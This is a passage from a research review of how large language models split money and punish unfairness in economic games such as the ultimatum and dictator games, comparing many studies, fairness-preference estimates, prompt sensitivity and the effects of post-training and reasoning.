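Four of the six models would accept less than the human benchmark of 22%, and two require more. GPT-5 mini would accept about 2 cents out of 10 dollars. Mistral usually requires an equal split, though its answers vary a lot.

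Among the models tested, those that offer more also tend to demand more. Mistral is both generous and firm, for example, while GPT-5 mini is neither. The large Llama is the main exception, ranking third for generosity and fifth for firmness. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but generosity and firmness may be related even if they are separate traits.

The gap between what a model offers and what it will accept is clearest for the large Llama when it plays for itself against another AI. With 10 dollars at stake, the regression estimates imply that it offers about 92% as proposer and accepts as little as about 2% as responder. Its minimum acceptable share rises with the sum, to roughly half at 10,000 dollars. Averaged over all sums and proposers, the minimums of DeepSeek, Gemma and the small Llama fall by 5 to 7 percentage points for each tenfold rise in the sum, and those of Mistral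 and GPT-5 mini hardly change.

Two of these averages can be converted into envy parameters with the formula α = s/(1 − 2s), where s is now a share of the total:

- For the small Llama, 0.363/(1 − 0.725) gives an α of about 1.3.
- For Mistral, 0.467/(1 − 0.934) gives an α of about 7.1.

The first figure is somewhat above the human range that Corazzini and colleagues cite, and the second exceeds the α of 4 that Fehr and Schmidt gave their most envious group. Neither should be taken literally, because the formula rises steeply near one half. A minimum of 45% implies an α of 4.5, a minimum of 49% implies 24.5, and a model that demands exactly half has no finite α. Mistral's 7.1 comes from averaging many answers of one half with some lower ones.

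The small Llama's average of 1.3 combines settings in which it behaves very differently. It advises people to refuse anything under 50%, whatever the sum, but when it plays for itself against another AI, its minimum is about 23% for 10 dollars and drops to nearly nothing for large sums. Its average is also based on only 597 usable answers, compared with 1,400 for Gemma. DeepSeek's average apparently leaves out one of the four pairings, since the regressions contain no estimate for a person facing a person.

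### Punishing unfairness to others

Refusing a low offer is a way of paying to punish someone who has treated you badly. In a third-party punishment game, the player watches one person treat another unfairly and can pay to punish the offender. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran this game with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They gave each copy the age, gender and five psychological scores of one human participant.

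In each round, two players have earned 30 points together and one of them decides the split, which ranges in one-point steps from 15 points each to 20 for the divider and 10 for the other player. An observer with 10 points of its own can punish the divider by cutting the divider's earnings to zero, at a price set at between 0 and 9 points. Punishment doesn't change the other player's points. Each observer made 60 decisions, one for every combination of split and price.

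People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished far more often than people. Their odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, a model with 12 times the odds would punish 92% of the time.

The models also reacted differently to the size of the unfairness. They mostly did not punish the equal split, but their punishment rate jumped at 16 to 14 and stayed high for every more unequal split. At 16 to 14, the victim gets 47% of the points, more than people offer on average in the ultimatum game.

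Fehr-Schmidt envy can't easily explain this jump. The observer holds 10 points, so it is 5 points behind each of the other two under an equal split, and 6 behind one and 4 behind the other under a 16 to 14 split. Its total shortfall is 10 points for every split in the experiment. Punishing becomes slightly more attractive to an envious observer as the victim's share falls, but only gradually. A sudden change at the first unequal split looks more like the effect of a rule about how other people should divide things.

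The price of punishing affected the models' decisions less than people's. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each decision, and price accounted for 31% of its predictive weight for people and 11% to 28% for the models. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price than the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment cost more, which suggests that it understood the trade-off poorly.

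### Why defend someone else's share and not one's own?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned "punish unfairness" as the correct answer and apply it without much regard to circumstances. They add that a program with no real stakes may be more rigid about such a rule, because it loses nothing by giving up 9 points. But the lack of stakes can't explain the contrast with the ultimatum game. A program also loses nothing by refusing 1 dollar, so by the same reasoning models should refuse low offers there too.

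The idea that models give a learned answer could explain more if that answer differs between the ultimatum game and the third-party punishment game. Textbooks often introduce the ultimatum game with the solution that a rational responder accepts any offer above zero. Writing about third-party punishment is mostly about people who uphold norms at their own expense. A model that gives the expected answer in each game would accept an offer of 1 dollar for itself and punish a 16 to 14 split between strangers.

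Text about the ultimatum game contains both the theory and the record of people refusing offers, and the wording of the prompt may determine which of them a model reproduces. The explanations that GPT-5 mini wrote as proposer fit this account, since they often follow the textbook solution. So does the experiment by Aher and colleagues, where the largest model predicted refusals when the prompt asked what a named person would do. The account remains a conjecture, because nobody in these studies traced the answers back to the training text.

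Post-training could also play a part by teaching assistants to look after other people and not to press claims of their own. Araujo and Uhlig's prompts partly test this, since in half of them the money belongs to a person the model is advising. If models defended other people's shares in general, they should demand more in those prompts. Only the small Llama did. The other five demanded less for the person than for themselves, although the difference was tiny for GPT-5 mini and Gemma. So models' severity as observers doesn't carry over to bargaining for a user. They may treat judging whether someone broke a norm as a different task from getting a good result for one side.

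A preference for large total payouts would explain why models accept low offers, because refusing 1 dollar out of 100 destroys the other 99. Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma as closer to a utilitarian agent because it accepts nearly every offer. But a model with this preference would not punish anyone in the third-party game, where punishing an unequal split destroys at least 16 points and gives the victim nothing.

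Some of the contrast may come from how Liu and colleagues ran their game. Before each decision, participants and models rated how pleasant or unpleasant they found the split and how strongly they reacted. In a second experiment without the ratings, both people and models punished less. The ratings increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' choices. A simpler explanation is possibly that a model that has just written a very negative rating is more likely to follow it with a harsh decision.

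None of the ultimatum experiments above asked for such ratings, and a similar cue does make at least one model reject unfair offers more often. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced sadness or disgust in a small Qwen3 model, either by describing the feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activations. The model then rejected unfair splits more often than it did without the induced emotion. People who feel sad or disgusted also reject more.

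The contrast also comes largely from comparing different models. Only one version, the March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3, appears in both the third-party game and the stated-minimum comparison. It punished more than people did as an observer, but it was also the only model whose stated minimum was not below the human level. GPT-3.5 Turbo comes closer to showing the contrast within one model. Ross and colleagues estimated that its envy was below the human level, and its odds of punishing in the third-party game were 35 times the human odds. But the two teams used different releases of it, and only Liu and colleagues gave it a human character to play.

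## Are the even splits a preference for fairness?

GPT-4o gives away exactly half as a dictator but accepts 1 dollar out of 100 as a responder, so whatever produces its even splits does not also make it reject unequal offers. The even splits could come from a preference for equality, fear of rejection, repetition of published experiments, or a reaction to wording. These explanations imply different behaviour when the game changes.

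| Explanation | As dictator | As proposer | If the payoffs change | If only the wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for equality | Gives half | Offers half | Adjusts, still weighing equality | No change |
| Fear of rejection | Gives nothing | Offers what the other player will probably accept | Follows the other player's new minimum | No change |
| Repetition | Gives what people gave, or nothing as in textbooks | Offers 40–50%, or the minimum as in textbooks | Stays at the published figures | Changes if the game becomes hard to recognise |
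| Reaction to wording | Gives half if the prompt sounds like sharing | Offers half if the prompt sounds like sharing | Little change | Changes |

A language model could combine several of these. The Fehr-Schmidt model also divides a liking for equality into two parts, a dislike of being behind (envy) and a dislike of being ahead (guilt). A player with strong guilt and no envy gives half as dictator and accepts almost any offer as responder. Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma's play this way, as fairness tilted towards the other player's benefit. Accepting low offers is therefore evidence against a dislike of being behind, but a model that does so might still dislike being ahead.

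### Fear of rejection

Araujo and Uhlig asked their six models to write a reason before giving a number. Araujo and Uhlig then sorted the reasons into three groups, which correspond to hyper-fair offers, textbook play and human-like offers.

Concern about refusal appeared in all three groups. In many of their reasons for generous offers, models treated refusal as the main danger and recommended conceding more to make acceptance more likely. They mostly brought up fairness because the other player would be likely to accept a fair offer. When a model wrote that it didn't know the other player's needs or minimum, it recommended a generous split as the safe choice. Mistral used this reasoning to recommend keeping 1 dollar out of 10, writing that the offer should make a non-zero result as likely as possible without leaving the proposer "completely destitute".

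The models' reasons are often poor as calculations. Some call the game zero-sum, although a refusal costs both players money, and some appeal to tit-for-tat, a strategy that needs repeated rounds. DeepSeek justified an equal split of 10 dollars as the way to maximise the total for both players, but every accepted split adds up to 10. Araujo and Uhlig also count the claim that an altruistic split is a Nash equilibrium among the loose or wrong uses of game theory. That claim is partly right, because if a responder plans to refuse anything under 9 dollars, offering 9 is the proposer's best reply, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium, though not a subgame-perfect one.

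Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reason for an offer does not guarantee that the offer came from any coherent optimisation. Their data support this, since many models stopped splitting equally when the sum or the opponent changed but still explained their offers in terms of fairness.

The offers don't look like careful attempts to avoid rejection either. Araujo and Uhlig compared each proposer's payoff with the most it could have earned from a responder with a known minimum. They set that minimum at 25% for a person and, for an AI, at the average minimum the same model had stated as a responder. Playing for itself against another AI, the large Llama gave up 96% of the attainable payoff by offering nearly everything to a responder that would have accepted far less. GPT-5 mini gave up only 8% against another AI but about 60% against a person, because many of its offers to people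 fell below the 25% minimum.

Fear of rejection cannot explain gifts in the dictator game, because the recipient cannot refuse. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 all gave significantly more than people did as dictators, but only Qwen2.5 offered significantly more as proposer. Most of the models' excess over human generosity therefore appears in the dictator game. Confusing the two games would not explain the dictator gifts either, at least for GPT-4, which gave far more as dictator than it offered as proposer.

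### Repetition of published experiments

Both games appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model could be reproducing what it has read. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the textbook solution of a well-known game instead of working it out, and so don't depart from self-interest as people do. If so, models should offer close to the minimum, as GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 do. But Teo's review of the literature finds that models split money more evenly than people do. To produce even splits, models would have to retrieve the results of human experiments instead of the textbook solution.

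Araujo and Uhlig considered whether the models were reproducing published results, which they call "Parrot Mode", and concluded from the models' stated reasons that this plays little or no role. This evidence is weak, because a model can reproduce a published result without mentioning it, and they also distrust stated reasons as evidence of what caused a choice. A better test changes the payoffs so that the published behaviour is no longer profitable.

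Bin Tareaf built his twelve-model benchmark, SILICA, partly for this purpose. It covers five kinds of game, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and each has a variant in which the well-known human result is no longer the profitable one. In the ultimatum variant, a responder who refuses receives 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder that maximizes its points should refuse any offer below 40, while one that repeats the human pattern should still refuse only offers below about a third. The two therefore respond differently only to offers between 30 and 40.

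In the original design each model also played the proposer, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points. Each offer was played in twenty games under both payoff rules. The threshold he reports seems to be the highest offer a model refuses, so the minimum acceptable offer is just above it.

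| Model | Average offer as proposer | Threshold when refusing starts to pay 40 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 20% | Refuses 10 to 37 in over 95% of games, accepts 40 and above |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | Rises from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | Rises from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | Falls from 33 to 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | Falls from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | Appears for the first time, at 30 |
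| Qwen3-8B | 22% | None: accepts every offer under both rules |
| Phi-3 mini | 49% | None: refuses too little and too irregularly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | None: refuses too little and too irregularly |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | Does not move |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | Does not move |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | Does not move |

Bin Tareaf reports that three models' thresholds did not move, but his account of the results does not name them. The "does not move" entries are the three models that are not in his other groups. He adds that Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 refuse nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting always pays.

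By Bin Tareaf's count, only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, put its threshold where the payoffs required. Its choices matched the payoffs 98% of the time, against a median of 61% for all twelve models. The score should be read with caution, because a model that refused every offer would be right on at least six of the nine. R1-Distill is also a small model trained to imitate a larger one, and Bin Tareaf calls the result on reasoning exploratory because it rests on one case. R1-Distill offers 20%, and none of the seven models that offer close to half matched its score.

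The clearest sign of a memorised number comes from Qwen3-32B. It had no threshold in the standard game but had one at 30 in the variant, close to the human figure of about a third. It then accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have earned it 40, losing 7 and 3 points. Qwen3-8B's failure looks different, because it accepted even 10 points in the same situation. Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, whether they recognised the experiment, and their answers did not predict how they played.

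Araujo and Uhlig may be right that models rarely copy human results, but SILICA gives a less flattering reason than theirs. Most of these responders did not follow the human pattern, and most did not follow the payoffs either. However, the evidence concerns refusals by small open-weight models. Nobody has run the matching test on proposers, in which an even offer would no longer be sensible.

#### Where should a fair-minded responder draw the line?

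Bin Tareaf counts a threshold as correct if it sits where a self-interested responder would put it. A responder who dislikes inequality should often put it elsewhere. Suppose that the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal. A responder who refuses then has 40 points and is 40 ahead, which the Fehr-Schmidt model values at 40(1 − β). Accepting s points, for s up to 50, is worth s − α(100 − 2s). She accepts if

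s ≥ (40(1 − β) + 100α) / (1 + 2α)

A player with α = β = 0.6 would accept no less than 27 in the standard game and 35 in the variant. Among the offers Bin Tareaf tested, she would refuse 25 and accept 30 in the standard game, and refuse 33 and accept 37 in the variant. As a proposer, she would offer half. Qwen3-14B's results match all of these predictions, so a consistent dislike of inequality could also explain what he records as a threshold moved partway.

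Qwen2.5-7B's thresholds fit α = 1 and β = 0.3, but it offers 60% as proposer, which no Fehr-Schmidt player would do. When refusal pays 40, its threshold of 40 wouldn't cost a self-interested responder anything either, because accepting and refusing an offer of 40 pay the same. The falling thresholds of Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral don't fit any Fehr-Schmidt player, because the variant raises the minimum acceptable offer for every permitted α and β. With two adjustable parameters, one good match among twelve models may be luck.

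### A reaction to wording

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had ten open-weight models play the dictator game, including versions of Mistral, Phi, Gemma and Llama. Most gave close to half. They then estimated the Fehr-Schmidt parameters, which measure dislike of inequality, with a method that separates random variation in the answers from a steady preference. The estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than in typical human experiments and in earlier work such as that of Ross and colleagues.

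The size of such an estimate is less reliable than its direction. If a model gives half every time, we can conclude only that its β is above 1/2, and the estimate of how far above depends on what the researcher assumes about the random variation.

Cook and colleagues next masked the social context, for instance by presenting the decision as a currency exchange instead of an allocation between two parties. The models then kept more for themselves. Rewriting a prompt from the first person to the third person also changed the splits systematically. Giving the model a character to play had less effect. An earlier version, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City in November 2025 and listed there as Cook (2025), reports the same shift towards payoff-maximising choices.

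They also found that the reasoning some recent models write out before answering often refers to known results from game theory and behavioural economics. They did not try to separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the models' preferences. Masking may therefore work both by removing the cue to share and by making a famous experiment harder to recognise.

Masking is only limited evidence against a preference for fairness. A stable preference for equal outcomes should survive a new description of the same payoffs, but a currency exchange has no obvious recipient whose share could be unfair. Someone who insists on equal shares with a stranger has no reason to divide money evenly between two currencies. Human generosity also depends on the setting. For example, dictators give less when the rules also let them take money. A better test would keep the recipient and change only details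 that carry no information.

SILICA includes changes of this kind, such as presenting the same description of the player as a sentence, bullet points or a table, or replacing the letters that identified players with names. Across changes that left the information intact, average ultimatum offers varied by 48 points out of 100 for Qwen3-8B and 49 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B offers half under the standard prompt, so layout alone can undo its even split. Qwen1.5-7B also offers half, and its offers did not change. Bin Tareaf ran each version only twice per model and treats the ultimatum results as descriptive.

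Changes of layout significantly altered behaviour in 8 of the 71 comparisons that could be tested for significance. Changes of content, such as a self-interested character or an instruction to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111. A response to content is easier to defend, since telling a player to be selfish should affect its choices. Some effects of layout were still large. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Qwen3-14B is also the model whose refusals closely matched those of a Fehr-Schmidt player, and its sensitivity to the order of the actions makes it more plausible that the match was a coincidence.

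### A liking for equality

A general preference for equality should show up in tasks other than splitting cash. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest way to allocate indivisible goods, and sometimes money, among a few people who valued the goods differently. The problems came from an earlier study of human judgements, and each model answered each problem 100 times.

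One of their examples shows how ideas of fairness can conflict. One person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third good, the second person gets the first good and nobody gets the remaining one, each has a good they value at 35. That split is equal, but the first person would rather have the other's good. If each instead gets the good they value most, they have 45 and 40, which is slightly unequal, but neither envies the other.

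People in the earlier study often chose the allocation with the least inequality. The models rarely did so unless it was also envy-free, and they tolerated large gaps. But when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of allocations and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal one. The models may therefore have failed partly because finding an equal allocation requires searching through many combinations, whereas splitting 100 dollars evenly requires no search. The models dated from 2024 and acted as outside planners with no stake in the outcome.

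Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested three recent open-weight models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026): Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave each model fifteen sets of simple choices, mostly adapted from established instruments for measuring people's social and environmental preferences. Each model also played three social dilemmas, games in which individual and collective interests can conflict. Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. The three games did not include the dictator game or the ultimatum game.

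From the choices in each setting they estimated a utility function. Leaving out its term for environmental outcomes and a scaling constant, it is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y|

where X is the model's own payoff and Y the partner's. The weight m measures concern for money, a is the share of that concern that goes to the partner, and e is the weight on inequality. The method allows for imperfect decisions as well, such as short-sighted planning, repeating the last action or choosing at random now and then.

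In the simple choices, all three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally (*a* was near one half), but in every dilemma *a* was close to zero. The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings. Abels and colleagues then used the estimates from the simple choices to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game, where planning no longer matters. In every case the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

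When the researchers instructed the models to care only about equality, the average inequality weight estimated from the games was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The low weights therefore don't seem to result from a faulty instrument. But the researchers used only one wording for each game and each instruction, so nobody knows how much the estimates depend on phrasing.

These results seem to contradict those of Cook and colleagues, but the conflict comes partly from how the utility function is written. For a player who is ahead, the Fehr-Schmidt utility x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)x + βy, so a guilt parameter of one half is the same as caring equally about both payoffs. An even split of a fixed sum is consistent with either dislike of inequality or altruism, and a utility function with no separate term for altruism counts the gift as dislike of inequality. Abels and colleagues included an altruism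 term and also tested different language models.

Their formula also suggests how a model could give half and still accept 1 dollar. Take a dictator who gives away a share s, up to one half, of a total of 1. Each further unit given changes the utility by

m(2a − 1) + 2e

At a = 1/2 the first term vanishes, and the dictator is indifferent between all splits if e is zero. Any positive e, however small, makes an even split the best choice. As a responder, the same player gains m/2 from accepting any split of the whole sum, minus a tiny penalty for inequality, and gets nothing from refusing, so she accepts almost everything. GPT-4o showed this pattern in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and a concern for the joint total with a slight preference for equality is enough to produce it. Abels and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so the match is only suggestive. These preferences also can't explain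 hyper-fair offers, which would need a > 1/2.

### What "preference" can mean here

Economists often use "preference" without claiming that the chooser has an inner life. Cook and colleagues, who write that language models "don't actually want anything", define a model's preference as the utility function that best reproduces its choices, provided the choices are consistent enough to have one. By this definition, a model that always gives half as dictator has a preference for equal splits, but calling it a preference adds little to the observation that the model gives half.

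Bin Tareaf sets a stricter standard, accepting a threshold as evidence of a preference over outcomes only if it changes when the payoffs change. This rightly excludes a model that takes 10 points when it could have 40. The standard would work better if a fair-minded player's payoffs could also satisfy it, and the calculation for Qwen3-14B suggests they might.

Abels and colleagues also require a preference to predict choices in a setting other than the one that revealed it. Psychologists trust simple allocation tasks with people because the scores are reliable and predict what people do when money is at stake. The same has not been shown for language models. In the experiments with instructed characters, estimates from one dilemma generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly, so the models do have some stable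 tendencies in these games. Without instructions, the tendency that all three models shared across the games was to favour their own payoff.

A model that splits the money evenly in a dictator game will probably do so again when given a similar prompt. But the even split is poor evidence of the lowest offer the model will accept in an ultimatum game, or of how it will divide the money when the prompt describes a currency exchange.

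## What in training produces the even splits, and do they last across model generations?

All of a language model's behavior comes from training in some sense, so saying that training produced its even splits explains little unless we know which stage did. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text, most of it written by people, and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. For reasoning models, developers add training that rewards long chains of steps ending in a correct answer.

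Several researchers conjecture that post-training produces the even splits, but human text alone could explain much of the pattern. The splits differ between versions of one developer's models, and the share offered usually shrinks when a model reasons before it answers.

### Human text or post-training?

The most direct test would give the same game to a base model and to the assistant made from it. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, but researchers can give it an unfinished story and read off the likely next word, as Aher and colleagues did with Ms. Huang's decision. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that Cheung and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on moral dilemmas and found that RLHF strengthened biases such as a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. Post-training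 can therefore change how a model treats harm to others, though dividing money is a different task.

Training on text written by people might be enough to produce near-even offers in the ultimatum game, since people make such offers too. It explains the dictator game less well, because several models give much more than people do. But models learn from what people say about sharing as well as from what they do, and people may praise equal splits more often than they make them. A model that gives away half in the dictator game therefore did not necessarily learn to do so in post-training.

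Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, propose that the original training text contains many kinds of response to social dilemmas and that RLHF then favours the cooperative ones. They call this a possible explanation and did not test it. Araujo and Uhlig's suspicion about hyper-fair offers is also untested.

A developer could train an economic preference on purpose. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adjusted an open-weight model towards preset attitudes to financial risk, and its choices then closely matched the targets. This doesn't show that any developer set a target for sharing money. Even splits could equally be a side effect of training a model to be agreeable.

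### Do models from one developer behave alike?

If each developer's post-training shapes how its models share, models from the same developer should share in similar ways. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. Sixteen mostly small models played each other and a set of fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination.

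In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Most of the analysis concerns cooperation, averaged over ten games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The four larger Claude models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time.

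Affonso infers that post-training causes the difference. All the models did about equally well in games of coordination and strategy, which suggests that those skills come from the text that developers share, whereas cooperation varied with the developer. However, developers' pre-training data also differ, and cooperation varied widely among models from the same developer, from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google. In a separate comparison of the models' written reasoning, the clustering by developer disappeared without Anthropic's models. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model against a list of written principles, has a more consistent effect than RLHF, but adds that observational data cannot identify the cause.

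Different partners also partly explain the gap in cooperation between Anthropic's small and large models. Claude Haiku 4.5 played other models, which had cooperated in the previous round about 50% of the time. Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, which had cooperated 72% of the time. Both models mostly repaid cooperation and almost never forgave defection. If Haiku had met partners as cooperative as Opus's and reacted to them as it did to its own, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is rough because a partner such as tit-for-tat copies the model's own moves.

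Nor does a shared developer guarantee similar splits, since the two Claude models in the rupee experiment gave very different amounts as dictators.

#### Cooperation and bargaining demands

Affonso concludes that a model's cooperativeness and its toughness in bargaining are independent. He looked at the Nash demand game, in which two players simultaneously demand a share of 100 tokens. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. When models played each other, their average demands lay between 32% and 51%, whatever their cooperation rate.

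This agrees with the separation between generosity and firmness in the ultimatum game, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Only the sixteen mostly small models played each other, and they did not include the Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time. The most cooperative of the sixteen, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 57% of the time. Across all the demand games, Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41%, the low end of the range. Two players who each demand 41 of 100 tokens leave 18 unclaimed.

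#### Cooperation without the threat of retaliation

The last round of a repeated game helps separate generosity from caution, much as the dictator game does. Affonso told the models they would play ten rounds, so a player who cooperates only to avoid retaliation should stop in round ten, when retaliation is no longer possible. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5%. Opus 4.6 stayed at 57%, whereas people usually drop to between 10% and 20%.

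Affonso interprets the Claude result as cooperation for its own sake, but allows that these models may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Even here, a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its behavior, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61% to 32%.

### Changes from one generation to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation fell steadily across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's. But the OpenAI sequence runs from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, so it mixes models of different sizes. The table sorts the same figures by size.

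| Model line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, large | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

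The trends hold for the small models. Among the large ones, OpenAI's rate dropped and then mostly recovered within a single generation, and Google's fell from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The large models' rates are based on 56 to 90 trials each, compared with several hundred for each small model, but a fall of 20 points is hard to explain by chance alone. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, defection nearly doubles, from about 50% to about 94%, and cooperation falls to an eighth of its earlier level. These figures don't support Affonso's warning that a firm switching from the first model to the second would get one that defects 33 times as often.

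Cooperation is only an indirect guide to how a model divides money. The rupee experiment allows a small comparison of the splits themselves, with the prompts held constant. Dictator giving fell by about 15 points between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 generation, and rose by about 16 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both changes went in the same direction as the small models' cooperation rates. But ultimatum offers rose for both developers, by about 11 points for OpenAI and 36 for Google. A newer model can therefore give less as dictator but offer more as proposer, as one would expect if it gave more weight to the risk of rejection.

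The even split in the dictator game may last much better across generations when the prompt is plain and gives no argument for low offers. Huang and colleagues tested nine commercial models, from GPT-4.1 to models released in 2026, and all nine got identical scores. The most likely explanation is that every model gave half. If so, the even split survived several generations at three companies.

### What reasoning does to the split

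The clearest recent change in how these models play came with reasoning. In a 2024 experiment, Kitadai and colleagues prompted model-driven agents to reason more carefully in the ultimatum game, and the results moved towards the textbook solution and away from human play. Li and Shirado then compared four models without built-in reasoning to four counterparts that had it. Each model played each game 100 times. The table shows the average share given as dictator and the average minimum acceptable offer as responder.

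| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Gives as dictator | Minimum as responder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 10.0% → 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 9.2% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 10.0% → 21.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same, with extended thinking | 41.0% → 32.1% | Higher with thinking |

Reasoning lowered the dictator's gift in all four pairs but had no consistent effect on firmness. The minimum offer the models would accept rose for DeepSeek and Claude and fell slightly for the other two, though neither fall was statistically significant at the 5% level. DeepSeek-R1 gave less than DeepSeek-V3 and demanded more, so it is closer to a hard bargainer than any of the others.

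OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 runs. Its average of 42% and the reported spread match what one would get if it gave exactly half in the other 84. So o1 usually kept the even split and occasionally gave the textbook answer of nothing, rather than settling on a smaller share. DeepSeek-R1's gifts clustered near 28%, although the same model gave nothing under the rupee prompt.

In the prisoner's dilemma the change was larger. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 runs and o1 in 16. With reasoning, Gemini's cooperation fell from 96 runs to 3, but Claude's fell only from 100 to 96, so reasoning doesn't always lead a model to defect.

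#### A change in training or in the answer?

Most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in how they answer, and Li and Shirado assume, without being able to check, that the two members of each pair otherwise share their foundations. Two of their comparisons avoid this problem because each uses a single model. Switching on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode cut the dictator's gift by 9 points. When GPT-4o was asked to write out fifteen steps before deciding in a public goods game, cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. When it was asked to reflect on its first answer and decide again, cooperation fell by more than half.

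Since the model's parameters stayed the same, no stage of training can account for these drops. The same trained model can give either the generous or the selfish answer, and the steps it writes beforehand influence which one it gives. In one run, GPT-4o's steps ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". After writing that, a model is likely to defect, just as one prompted to discuss sharing might be likely to share.

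Li and Shirado also trace reasoning techniques back to programs that beat experts at poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and suggest that this origin explains the reasoning models' selfishness. This explanation is more speculative than their account of RLHF, and it fits poorly with Claude, which still cooperated almost every time.

Affonso found that DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%, and that switching on the thinking modes of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed cooperation by 2 points or less. Li and Shirado compared model pairs in single games, where defecting always earns more. Affonso mostly used repeated games, where a player who thinks ahead may see a reason to cooperate until near the end, so careful reasoning can lead to different choices in the two settings. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, too, the only reasoning-trained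 model was the only one whose refusals followed the payoffs.

#### One model that protects strangers and not itself

Li and Shirado also ran two games in which the models could punish someone by giving up 6 points to take away 30 of theirs. In one game, the partner had failed to return the model's gift. In the other, a stranger had taken points from another stranger. GPT-4o punished in 13 of 100 runs when it was the victim and in 98 of 100 when someone else was. o1 punished in 4 and 59 of 100 runs, respectively.

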